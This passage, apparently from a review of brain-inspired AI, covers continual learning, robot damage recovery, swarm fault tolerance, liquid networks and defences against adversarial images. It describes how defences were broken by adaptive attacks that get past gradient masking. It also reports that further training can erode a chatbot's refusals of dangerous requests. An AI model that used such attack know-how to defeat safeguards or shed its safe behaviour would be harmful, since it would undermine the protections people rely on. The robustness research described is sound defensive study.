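*Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) describes a later, broader comparison by two of the same researchers and a colleague. They trained similar networks to recognise 100 kinds of photograph, introduced in ten batches of ten kinds. In the easier version of the test, the network was told which batch a picture came from, so it had only ten answers to choose between. In the harder version, it had to choose among all 100. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly.

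| Method | Batch known | Batch unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, one batch after another | 61.4 | 7.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.3 | 8.2 |
| Brain-inspired replay | 79.1 | 25.8 |
| Replay of 100 stored pictures per kind | 76.4 | 37.6 |
| Training on all the data at once | 78.8 | 49.8 |

Elastic weight consolidation does very well in the first column and very poorly in the second. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that protecting old knowledge isn't enough if the network has never had a reason to compare, say, a cat with a cow. Replay gives it examples of both together. The method's result in the first column is also less impressive than it looks, because dividing the available weights among ten small separate networks scored 76.8%.

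In the harder test, brain-inspired replay more than tripled the score of ordinary training, but storing a fifth of the pictures did much better still. With handwritten digits, brain-inspired replay scored 94.4%, while storing 100 of the roughly 6,000 images of each digit scored 88.8%. Imitations can therefore beat a small set of stored pictures when the pictures are simple enough to imitate. The researchers warn that such comparisons depend heavily on how much data the storage method may keep.

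One result in the harder photograph test complicates the case for replay. A method that learned a separate generative model for each kind of picture, then classified each new picture by which model fitted it best, scored 46.8%, close to the score from training on everything at once. It stored no pictures and replayed nothing, though like brain-inspired replay it used extra network capacity.

This comparison dates from 2022 and used networks tiny by current standards, so its percentages are now mainly of historical interest. Brain-inspired methods have continued to improve. *Continual learning of multiple cognitive functions with a brain-inspired temporal development mechanism* reports that a 2026 method scored 87.1% on the same photographs in ten batches, 2.9 points higher than DER++, which replays stored examples. Those scores come from a different set-up, so they can't be added to the table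 above.

### Networks that stop learning

Dohare and colleagues at the University of Alberta, including Richard Sutton, found that a network can gradually lose its ability to learn anything new, which they call loss of plasticity. This is a different problem from forgetting old skills, and keeping all the old data doesn't solve it.

In the first test, networks worked through a long series of small problems, in each of which they had to distinguish two kinds of photograph, such as cats and houses. The problems did not get harder. The networks classified up to 88% of photographs correctly in early problems, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a linear model (one with no hidden layers) or worse.

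In the second test, a network learned to recognize 100 kinds of photograph, adding five at a time while it kept training on all the earlier ones. At each stage, the researchers compared it with a new network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The older network did better at first because of its earlier training, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Storing the old data had not been enough to keep it learning as well as a new network.

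A simulated ant did even worse. Its walking improved for about 3 million training steps, then collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed. Most of the units in its network had become dormant.

The team's remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny proportion of little-used units to random values at each step. With it, the network in the photograph test no longer fell behind one trained from scratch. A standard technique that discourages large weights also helped in many cases. On the small photograph problems, this technique let the network keep improving for at least 5,000 tasks, though continual backpropagation did best. For the ant, this technique alone made the weights so small that the ant never settled into a good way of walking.

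Dohare and colleagues trace continual backpropagation to a line of programs that generate features at random and keep the useful ones, starting with Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium in 1959. That makes it a poor example of biomimicry, even though neuroscientists also use the word "plasticity" and adult brains grow some new neurons.

### Giving language models several speeds of memory

Most language models avoid these problems by not learning after release. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a research roadmap from April 2026, Zador, Fellous and colleagues describe AI models as generally frozen once training ends. Developers work around this without changing a model's weights by letting it look up documents or by giving it a longer context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once. They can also train it further on new material, but Zador and colleagues note that this degrades what it learned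 before.

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare a language model to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but can't form new lasting memories. They drew their idea for a remedy from brain waves. Fast gamma waves, at 30 to 150 cycles a second, accompany sensory processing, while waves below 8 cycles a second are involved in consolidating memories. In an ordinary transformer, attention responds to every new word and the stored weights never change during use, with nothing updating at speeds in between.

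The Hope system adds intermediate update speeds through a chain of blocks whose weights keep changing as the model reads, some often and some rarely. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon overwrite what they hold. The slow ones keep it longer, so the model can partly recover what a fast block has lost. The design copies only the memory consolidation that happens during or soon after learning, not the replay that happens during sleep.

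The team adapted Llama 3 models, the larger with 8 billion weights, and had them learn to sort text into a growing number of categories, such as the topics of bank customers' questions. Hope beat both elastic weight consolidation and an unmodified model that relied on examples in its prompt. But the comparison didn't include a model that replayed stored examples or retrained on all the data, so it doesn't show whether Hope beats these simpler methods.

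A second experiment gives better evidence about the borrowed idea. The models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang from material in their context. When they learned the languages one after the other, the unmodified model's translations got much worse. Hope did better with each extra level of memory, and with three it almost matched the unmodified model's results on each language separately. This is fairly good evidence that running memory at several speeds reduces forgetting. It would be stronger if the experiment had included a control with the same amount of changeable memory running at one speed.

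Behrouz and colleagues also removed Hope's parts one by one, but they measured general language ability rather than forgetting. Average accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 58.1% to 57.3% without the multi-speed memory, and to 55.1% without one of the parts that lets the model adjust its own learning. The team doesn't claim to have solved catastrophic forgetting, which it regards as a natural result of compressing a growing amount of information into a limited network.

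All these results come from research models, not from continually learning systems in public use. Experience replay has been adopted most widely, and by 2020 it was already a common tool for training agents. But an agent trained with replay can still stop learning once it is released.

### The model that was tested

A frozen model doesn't change after its makers test it. Zador and colleagues, who want AI to learn continually, acknowledge that a model that keeps changing would be hard to certify and regulate. They give the example of a program that reads medical scans, which often gets worse when it moves to a hospital with different scanners. If the program is frozen, it can't correct itself. A program that kept learning might adapt, but after a year every hospital would have a slightly different version, and nobody would have tested most of them.

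A model can also forget safe behaviour. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training on harmless material could make chatbots more willing to answer dangerous requests. A developer might be able to prevent this by treating refusal of such requests as the old task and protecting it with elastic weight consolidation. But the method measures each weight's importance only on the examples the developer supplies, and in the Breakout test it missed weights that mattered. It could also protect unwanted behaviour that nobody had noticed.

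Retraining a model from time to time has the advantage of producing distinct versions, so the developer can test each one before release and go back to the previous one if something is wrong. A developer could check a continually learning model the same way, by saving copies and testing them before users get them. That is practical for a monthly update, but much less so for a model that changes with every conversation.

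## Can machines recover from damage and unfamiliar conditions as animals do?

A robot that loses a leg during a rescue can't wait for its makers to retrain it, so it must adapt by itself. Animals do this well. A dog that loses a leg soon learns to hop on the other three without knowing anything about anatomy. Engineers have tried to give machines a similar ability to adapt to damage and to unfamiliar places and goals.

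### Learning to limp

A damaged robot usually diagnoses the fault with sensors, then switches to a plan its designers wrote for that fault. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, object that such sensors are expensive, that the diagnosis may be wrong, and that designers can't foresee every fault. An injured animal instead tries different ways of moving until it finds one that hurts less. Robots could also learn by trial and error, but the methods available at the time either searched only a handful of behaviours or took hours.

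The team did most of the searching before the robot was damaged. Their six-legged robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers controlled its gait, far too many to search on a damaged robot. So they described each gait by six numbers, the share of time each leg spends on the ground. Allowing five possible values for each leg gives 5⁶ = 15,625 kinds of gait. An evolutionary search in a simulator tried millions of gaits and kept the fastest of each kind. The resulting map held about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed.

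When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it tries the most promising gait on the map and measures its speed with an onboard camera. It then corrects the prediction for that gait and, to a lesser extent, for similar ones. If it has lost its middle left leg and tries a gait that relies on that leg, the gait fails and the predictions drop for every gait that uses the leg heavily. The robot then tries a gait from another part of the map. It also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. It stops when a gait's measured speed is more than 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

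The researchers compared the results with a standard hand-designed gait. These are median speeds in metres per second.

| Condition | Standard gait | Gait found by trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

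Across the four kinds of unrepaired damage, the robot typically needed eight trials and 66 seconds to recover. The team also broke the joints of a robot arm in 14 ways, and the arm usually relearned how to drop a ball into a bin in under 30 seconds.

The standard gait is a weak comparison because it never adjusts. For a better test, the team removed the map and ran the same kind of search directly on the 36 numbers. This search found no working gait, so the knowledge gathered beforehand was essential. Cully and colleagues say that an injured animal similarly draws on what it already knows about its body and tries a few very different options, though they say it doesn't use their algorithm. The shared strategy measurably helped the robot, but an engineer could have devised it without studying animals.

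The method works only if some of the intact robot's gaits still work after damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) notes that this is true mainly of complex machines, such as humanoids and robots with many legs. A two-wheeled robot that loses a wheel has few other ways to move. The walking robot also scored each trial only by speed, so a robot working near people would need separate limits on what it may try.

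### Patterns that regrow

A robot can learn to limp after losing a leg, but a salamander can grow a new one. Each of the salamander's cells responds to its neighbours, and together they rebuild the limb without outside direction and then stop. Mordvintsev, Randazzo and colleagues (2020) built a simple computer model of this process in *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*.

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all follow the same rule for changing in response to their neighbours. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Mordvintsev's team replaced the handwritten rule with a small neural network of about 8,000 weights. Every cell runs the same network, much as nearly every cell in a body carries the same genes. Each cell stores 16 numbers. Four set its colour and transparency, and the others can act as signals,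 somewhat like the chemicals passed between living cells.

The researchers trained the network to turn a single live cell into a target picture, such as a lizard, over several dozen steps. Networks trained only to grow the picture often let it spread out of control or decay afterwards. The team then trained networks to hold the picture steady for longer, and many of these could regrow missing parts without being trained to. Quanta Magazine reports that this unplanned regrowth, in virtual butterflies, first persuaded Mordvintsev that the work was promising. The regrowth probably occurred because a network has to correct small errors to hold a picture steady, and the same process can correct a large error such as a missing wing. The researchers later erased parts of the picture during training, which made regrowth more reliable.

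*Variational Neural Cellular Automata* (2022) points out that these automata could regrow only the single pattern they had learned. They may also fail to recover from damage unlike any in their training. The developer esychology presented a high-resolution version in a forum post, *Show HN* (2026), and one user found that five brush strokes were enough to destroy a picture of a kitten.

A computer can restore a damaged picture perfectly by reloading the file, so regrowth from local rules is more useful where no central computer holds a copy or where each part has to determine its own role. Researchers have since trained such automata to build three-dimensional structures and simple working machines that repair themselves. In *Self-classifying MNIST Digits* (2020), the cells that make up a handwritten digit exchange signals until they converge on a shared label for it. *Self-Organising Textures*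 (2021) applies the method to surface patterns. All of this happens in simulation, where new cells require no physical material, whereas a robot would need a supply of spare parts.

### When one robot holds back the rest

Robot swarms also rely on many similar units that follow local rules. Their designers borrow from ants, bees and flocking birds, and often assume that a swarm will survive the loss of a few members. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers asserted such robustness much more often than they tested it.

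Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested a group of ten small wheeled robots that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect only whether the beacon's light reached it or was blocked by another robot, not where the beacon was. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade did. Any robot that had gone 2.5 seconds without having to avoid another turned towards the middle of the group. These rules moved the group slowly towards the beacon, provided at least five robots were working.

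The researchers then made some robots fail. A robot that failed completely caused little trouble because the others went round it. A robot whose motors had failed but whose signals still worked caused much more, because its neighbours kept treating it as a member of the group and stayed close, which held the swarm back. The table gives the average time the swarm took to leave the failed robots behind.

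| Failure | Time in seconds |
|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 |

When two robots partly failed, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. Even in the other six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

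Adding more robots makes the problem worse. In this system, a swarm of N robots has a width proportional to √N and moves at a speed proportional to 1/√N, so the time it needs to get clear of a failed robot grows in proportion to N. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so forty would take nearly an hour. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, four or five more would fail during that hour. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that a swarm can tolerate the failure of a tenth of its members, which is four robots here, and they estimate the reliability of a forty-robot swarm at only about 50%.

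That figure is rough, since it extrapolates from ten robots and treats every failure as the worst kind. But the experiments with real robots are a clear counterexample to the belief that swarms are automatically robust. Better parts would help a great deal. According to the model, if robots ran for 24 hours between failures instead of eight, the size of a swarm that is 90% reliable would rise from 20 robots to 70.

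Bjerknes and Winfield also suggested giving swarms something like an immune response, so that healthy robots could deal with faulty ones. *An immune-inspired swarm aggregation algorithm for self-healing swarm robotic systems* (Timmis, Ismail and colleagues, 2016) builds on this suggestion with a method based on granulomas, the clusters of immune cells that wall off infected cells in diseases such as tuberculosis. Healthy robots gather round one that is running out of energy and share some of theirs, while the rest of the swarm goes past. The team reported that this allowed a swarm to recover from certain kinds of partial failure. Ismail's thesis, *Immune-inspired self-healing swarm robotic systems*, tested the approach in simulation on robots that lost energy while heading for a beacon.

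Low energy is a convenient fault to choose because a robot can read its own battery level and another robot could in principle recharge it. A jammed wheel is harder to detect and can't be fixed by sharing energy. *Immune-Inspired Fault Diagnosis for Robot Swarms* (O’Keeffe, 2019) argued that earlier repair methods for swarms had left out diagnosis. Cully's walking robot didn't need a diagnosis because it could measure its own speed and try something else. But a robot in a swarm has to decide whether to help a slow neighbour, avoid it or leave it behind, and the right choice depends on what is wrong with it.

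A more recent approach borrows from factory maintenance rather than biology. In *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), robots get repairs when their performance starts to decline, before they fail. In almost all the cases tested, this worked as well as or better than reacting after a fault.

### A worm at the wheel

An undamaged machine can still fail when its surroundings change. Some researchers have looked for a solution in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them. Yet the worm moves reliably and steers by chemicals and temperature, as *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (2026) notes.

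Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018), in *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, took the circuit that makes the worm back away from a tap, kept its wiring, and searched for new connection strengths that would make it do other jobs. The circuit controlled several simple simulated systems and parked a small rover. They reported that it did as well as deep neural networks, and it had so few neurons that a person could follow what each one was doing.

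Later versions, called neural circuit policies, kept only the general layout of the worm's nervous system. Sensory neurons feed interneurons, which feed command neurons, which feed motor neurons, and most possible connections are absent. In 2020 Lechner, Hasani and their colleagues used 19 such neurons, with 253 connections, to steer a car within its lane. They reported that the system handled noisy camera images better than much larger networks did. The number 19 is a little misleading, though, because a convolutional network containing most of the system's weights first reduced each image to 32 features.

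The neurons themselves are unusual too. A unit in an ordinary network computes its output from its inputs in one go. A liquid neuron has a state that changes continuously, a bit like the water level in a leaking tank. Its input affects both the level it moves towards and how fast it gets there. Hasani and colleagues set out the equation in *Liquid Time-constant Networks* (2020). The time the neuron takes to respond works out as

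τ / (1 + τf)

where τ is its response time with no input and f measures how strongly the input is driving it. If τ is one second and f is 0, the neuron takes about a second to cover most of the distance to its new level. If f rises to 9, it takes a tenth of a second. It can therefore react quickly to a sudden change and average out small fluctuations the rest of the time. Solving the equation in many tiny steps is slow, so the researchers later found a formula that approximates the answer directly.

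In 2023 Makram Chahine, Hasani and others at MIT tested liquid networks on drones. The networks learned to fly towards a target by imitating a human pilot in a wood, and the team then tried them in other seasons and in a built-up area. The liquid networks handled the new surroundings better than standard networks with memory, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which is evidence that they can adapt to unfamiliar conditions. But a liquid network differs from an LSTM in both its neurons and its wiring, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped, or whether the neurons or the wiring need to resemble a worm's.

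Hasani, Lechner and two colleagues founded Liquid AI to develop the technology. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes the company's first language models as using liquid neural networks. A survey, *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026), says that the second generation of models, LFM2, scaled "liquid-inspired" designs to billions of weights.

Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) shows that the released models kept little of the worm-inspired design and contain no liquid neurons. The company ran an automated search for the best model design for phones and laptops, with liquid networks among the many candidate components. The search scored each design on more than 50 internal tests of quality and on its speed and memory use on real devices. It repeatedly selected a simple combination of short convolutions, which mix information from a few neighbouring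 pieces of text, and a small number of attention layers like those in a transformer. The model with 1.2 billion weights has ten convolutional layers and six attention layers.

Liquid AI itself compares the search to an ablation. Once a design had a few attention layers, adding more elaborate components didn't improve its overall quality and usually made it slower or increased its memory use. The convolutions' input-dependent gates faintly resemble a liquid neuron, but many ordinary networks have gates too. The search selected for good answers on a phone, not safe flight in a strange place, so its result doesn't count against the drone tests. But it does mean that LFM2's commercial success would not be evidence for copying worms.

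### Planning with a map in the head

Liquid networks steer from moment to moment, but many animals also plan ahead. Before a rat sets off for home, cells in its hippocampus, each representing a location, fire in sequences that trace possible routes. If an experimenter adds a barrier, the sequences trace routes around it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built an artificial planner based on this idea in *Neural sampling from cognitive maps enables goal-directed imagination and planning*.

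The planner represents each situation as a point in a space with about 1,000 dimensions, and each action as an arrow from one point to another. As it explores, it compares the point it predicted for each action with the point it reached, then adjusts the points and arrows to reduce the error. It also learns which actions tend to close a given gap between two points.

Suppose the map is flat and the goal lies three steps east and four steps north. A step east scores 3 and a step north scores 4, so the planner chooses north. Before moving, it adds the arrow for "north" to its current position and chooses again from there, ruling out actions that would be impossible, until the planned route reaches the goal. A little random noise in the scores makes each route different, so the planner can produce several and pick the best.

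Lin and colleagues first tested the system in a square arena, where it planned routes across a quarter it had never visited. Its routes also bent around obstacles and closely resembled those recorded in rats, but the researchers had supplied the obstacles' positions and added a force that pushed routes away from them. The detours are therefore weak evidence of what the map can do.

The planner also had to find short paths through random networks of linked points. Three established search algorithms always found the shortest paths. The planner's paths were nearly as short in small networks and somewhat longer in large ones, but it examined far fewer points and needed no time to replan when the goal changed.

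In the hardest test, the planner had to take apart a silhouette made of building blocks. It learned from shapes made of five blocks and then solved unseen shapes made of eight. When each method could make fewer than 20 attempts, it did substantially better than a reinforcement learning agent and a controller that predicted the results of its actions. It also beat a version without noise, which Stöckl, Yang and Maass (2024) had introduced in *Local prediction-learning in high-dimensional spaces enables neural networks to plan*. That comparison is an ablation showing that the noise helped. Only the arena test used a model of the cells that give rats a grid-like map of space. The other two tests used a general-purpose map, so a close copy of the rat's wasn't necessary.

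Graz University of Technology (2026) says the system uses much less energy than deep networks or language models. Lin and colleagues support this mainly by arguing that its simple learning rule would suit low-power chips. They compared it with other planners on success, path length, points examined and replanning time, but not on energy. Maass describes the work as being at a relatively early stage, and the team doesn't present it as a rival to language models. A U-shaped obstacle can trap the planner because the way out leads away from the goal. More noise can free it but may make its plans less stable.

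The planner adapts quickly to a new goal because its arrows still describe what its actions do. If a leg broke, the arrow for "step forward" would be wrong, and the planner would have to learn it again by moving. *Robot Arm Control via Cognitive Map Learners* (2026) uses a related planner to control an arm, but with arrows calculated in advance instead of learned. A bent joint could make those calculations wrong, and the arm would then need some way to notice and correct the errors.

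## Does copying the visual brain protect AI against manipulated images?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misreads it. A network that correctly labels a photograph of a school bus may call it an ostrich after changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers described the problem in image networks in 2013 and have since found similar weaknesses in language models and in programs that play Go better than any human.

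Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a common explanation in 2014. Networks add up many inputs, so a slight change to one pixel hardly affects the total. But a picture has thousands of pixels, and if each one shifts slightly in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the effects accumulate. The effects of random specks mostly cancel out, so a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify a manipulated one.

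People usually see nothing wrong with manipulated images that fool neural networks, so Mineault and colleagues argue that the solution may lie in the human senses. Comparing people with networks is a little unfair, because attackers design the images to fool networks and can't calculate the equivalent attack on a person's brain. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that images that fool many different networks also influence the answers of people who see them only briefly, so some of our resistance may come from having time to look properly.

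### A defence modelled on dendrites

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) based the defense in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* on dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives signals. Parts of a dendrite behave like switches, staying off until the input is strong and then turning fully on. As a result, only about ten to a hundred inputs can add together in the simple way that makes artificial networks vulnerable. A small disturbance also rarely flips a switch that is firmly on or off.

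The researchers added a training penalty that pushed the network's units towards their extremes, where a small change in the input hardly alters the output. They did not simulate dendrites. An ordinary convolutional network (the design inspired by the visual cortex) correctly classified 5.62% of manipulated handwritten digits, compared with 83.83% for one trained on adversarial examples and 98.45% for the network with the new penalty. On unaltered digits, the network with the penalty did almost as well as the ordinary one.

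Within weeks, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, offered a different explanation for the defence's success. They built their own version, and at first it too did very well, reading 96.6% of manipulated digits correctly. But the test altered images using the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much a small change in each pixel would affect the network's error. With the units at their extremes, most of these numbers were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. For 97.9% of the digits the whole list was zero, so the test software left the picture unchanged and the network was scored on an ordinary digit.

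After Brendel and Bethge recovered a usable gradient, accuracy fell to 1.7%. They didn't have the original code, so they concluded only that Nayebi and Ganguli's result likely had the same cause.

### Why fragile networks pass tests

Researchers call this problem gradient masking. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, applies the term to any defence that works by making the gradient useless to the attacker, whether or not the designer intended it. In his example, a program rounds the brightness of each pixel to the nearest of a few hundred levels before passing the picture to a network. A tiny change in brightness almost never moves a pixel to a different level, so the gradient is zero and the network appears perfectly stable, although it is as fragile as it was without the rounding.

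A designer can easily make this mistake in good faith, because a poor search for attacks can give the same high score as a robust network. Real attackers won't limit themselves to the designer's test, so researchers now expect defences to be tested with adaptive attacks, which the tester plans using knowledge of how the defence works. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven depended on masked gradients. They broke six of those completely and the seventh partly.

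### A simulated visual cortex

A more literal copy of the brain did better. *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (Dapello, Marques et al., 2020) reports that convolutional networks were harder to fool if one of their layers responded more like V1, the primary visual cortex. The team then built VOneNet, which replaces the start of an ordinary network with a fixed model of V1. The model has both simple and complex cells, and its filters detect edges at various angles and sizes, in proportions measured in real neurons. It also adds random noise, because a real neuron responds slightly differently each time it receives the same input.

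The simulated cortex raised accuracy on manipulated photographs by 37.1 percentage points in ResNet50, a widely used network, and by 18.1 points in the older AlexNet, according to Mineault and colleagues' survey. Dapello and colleagues reported that every part of the simulated cortex contributed to the improvement.

These gains are large, but only relative to networks with no defence. The strength of the attack also matters. Researchers usually measure it by the most the attack may change any pixel, and for small colour photographs the standard limit is 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%. In *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, Su and Kempe (2023) say that VOneNet compared well with adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) only because the attacks were at a sixteenth of the standard strength.

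They repeated the comparison at full strength with a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They also replaced the simulated cortex with wavelets, a mathematical method for breaking a picture into patterns at different scales. The figures are percentages of pictures classified correctly.

| Network | Unaltered pictures | Manipulated pictures |
|---|---|---|
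| Simulated V1, neuron-like noise | 58.7 | 9.5 |
| Simulated V1, plain noise | 63.8 | 0.0 |
| Simulated V1, no noise | 64.4 | 0.9 |
| Wavelets, plain noise | 46.1 | 24.8 |
| Wavelets, no noise | 76.4 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial training | 58.1 | 31.5 |

Copying V1 had an effect, since an undefended network scores zero at this attack strength and neuron-like noise worked better than plain noise in the simulated cortex. But randomly guessing among the ten categories would score 10%. The wavelets did much better without any monkey data, although they made many more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

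The wavelet result needs some caution because it also depends on noise, which can mislead tests. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, the simulated cortex scored 27.6% and adversarial training scored 26.2%, which would have made the simulated cortex look slightly better.

*Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that noise makes a network's internal responses to clean and manipulated inputs overlap, so the manipulation has less effect. The noise helped models of hearing as well as vision, but there was a trade-off with accuracy on clean inputs.

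*Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) reaches a conclusion more favourable to biology, but only for networks whose first stage resembles V1. Its tests included 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption. This conclusion doesn't contradict Su and Kempe, because a close match to V1 could matter in those networks even if an entirely different first stage works better.

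### Learning from monkey recordings

Engineers can also keep a network's design and add brain recordings to its training data. The network learns to label pictures and to respond to them somewhat as the recorded neurons did. Mineault and colleagues describe one network trained partly on recordings from 188 neurons in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, made while the monkey viewed 2,880 pictures. Its accuracy under attack rose by 20.9 points, but the attack could change each pixel by only about a thousandth of the brightness range, roughly a thirtieth of the standard limit for CIFAR-10.

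Another network trained on recordings from 458 neurons in macaque V1 and gained 9 points on a test with distorted pictures. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (2024) reports that networks trained this way focused more on the important parts of a picture and less on noise. That is useful for a camera in bad weather, but handling ordinary distortion doesn't show that a network can resist an attacker.

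Mineault and colleagues complain that most of these papers compare their networks only with undefended ones. For a fairer comparison, they ran a simulation with a robust artificial network in place of the brain. On simple artificial data, a network that learned only from labels got 45% right under attack. One that also imitated the robust network's internal responses got 62%, and one given adversarial training got 68%. Adding imitation to adversarial training raised accuracy by at most one percentage point, and they estimate that roughly doubling the computing power could achieve the same gain.

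Even that small benefit may be hard to get from a real brain. When the team repeated the simulation with photographs and added noise to the responses, the benefit shrank and eventually disappeared. Recordings from real neurons are noisy, so the researchers suggest using them to build a digital twin, which could filter out some of the noise, and then training the network to imitate the twin.

The survey estimates that accounting for 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses would take about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. Those responses were mostly to natural pictures similar to the ones used in training. The figures are for modelling neurons, and the survey doesn't estimate how much data would make a network robust. It reports that no one was yet known to have trained a network simply to imitate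 brain recordings on a large scale and then tested it against attacks.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic doubt about copying these neurons. The team, which included two researchers who had worked on VOneNet, tested a monkey's neurons directly. They built a model of 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, used it to find small image changes that should alter each site's response, and showed the monkey the altered pictures. Over six days, they improved the model with each new set of recordings.

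The sites in the monkey's brain were about ten times less sensitive to small image changes than units in an ordinary network, but units in networks with adversarial training were slightly less sensitive still. The comparison probably favoured the monkey, because the researchers had complete knowledge of the artificial networks and only an approximate model of the monkey's neurons. One site normally responded to dogs among the least, but a small change to a picture of a dog made it fire as strongly as it did for the kind of picture that normally produced its strongest response.

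The experiment measured individual neurons rather than what the monkey perceived, so the monkey may still have seen a dog. Its brain could combine signals from many neurons in a way that cancels their individual errors, or gather more information over time. If so, copying the responses of individual neurons would miss what makes vision robust.

### Eye movements and an auction

Human eyes constantly make tiny, involuntary movements called microsaccades, and larger movements bring different parts of a scene into sharp focus. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) of Google DeepMind tried to copy this by giving their network several versions of each picture at once, at four resolutions, with small random shifts and changes in noise, contrast and colour.

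Microsaccades are usually thought to stop an image from fading on the retina. Fort and Lakshminarayanan only hypothesised that these small eye movements also make vision more robust, so the biological argument was tentative from the start.

The defence also let several layers of the network vote on the answer, an idea that did not come from the eye. The researchers did this because they had noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its earlier layers often still respond as if to a dog. To stop one overconfident layer from deciding the result, they gave less weight to extreme votes, an approach borrowed from auctions in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

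The combined system reportedly classified about 72% of manipulated CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Without adversarial training, it roughly matched the best defences on CIFAR-10 and beat them on CIFAR-100. Its image recognition also seemed more like people's. When the researchers altered a picture until the network gave it a chosen label, the result often looked like what the label described, whereas with ordinary networks it tends to look like noise.

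Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the system using its published code. It scored 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 with the original kind of test, but 11% and 14% with an adaptive attack. The random changes and the voting had masked the gradient, much as the extreme units had in the dendrite-based defence seven years earlier. The human-looking pictures were also misleading, because fragile networks can produce them too, although robust ones often do.

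An existing check could have pointed to the problem. It modifies a network so that every picture is certain to have a successful attack nearby, then measures how often the test finds one. The original test found one only 60% of the time. Fort later discovered that, in the first version of the report by Zhang's team, a bug had allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. The corrected attack still broke the defence, but the team did not test Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best models, which included adversarial training, because they weren't public.

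### What the strongest defences use

Some defences offer mathematical guarantees against changes up to a certain size. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, among defences supported by experiments alone, only those based on adversarial training had held up. Adversarial training works because the network practises on the kind of input that would otherwise fool it. The method isn't obviously borrowed from biology, and Nayebi and Ganguli doubted that brains search for their own adversarial examples and train on them.

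Adversarial training needs a lot of data and computing power. Mineault and colleagues say that the best networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took about as much computing power to train as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and still did worse than people. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best network got about 74% of manipulated CIFAR-10 pictures right. They estimated that people would get only about 90% right, partly because some attacks change these small pictures so much that the original label no longer fits.

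*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) tested whether adversarial training makes a network more like a brain as a side effect, using nine adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. Their internal responses differed greatly from those of ordinary networks but were no closer to the responses in a monkey's visual cortex.

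## Can AI be defended by copying the immune system?

Animals, like AI systems, can face attackers that change their methods. Microbes evolve far faster than their hosts, yet animals recover from most infections. Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to copy the immune system, first to protect ordinary computers and more recently to protect AI.

### What there is to copy

Innate immunity is the general-purpose defence an animal has from birth. Skin keeps most microbes out, and cells such as macrophages swallow anything with common microbial features, like pieces of bacterial cell wall. This response starts within hours but changes little from one infection to the next.

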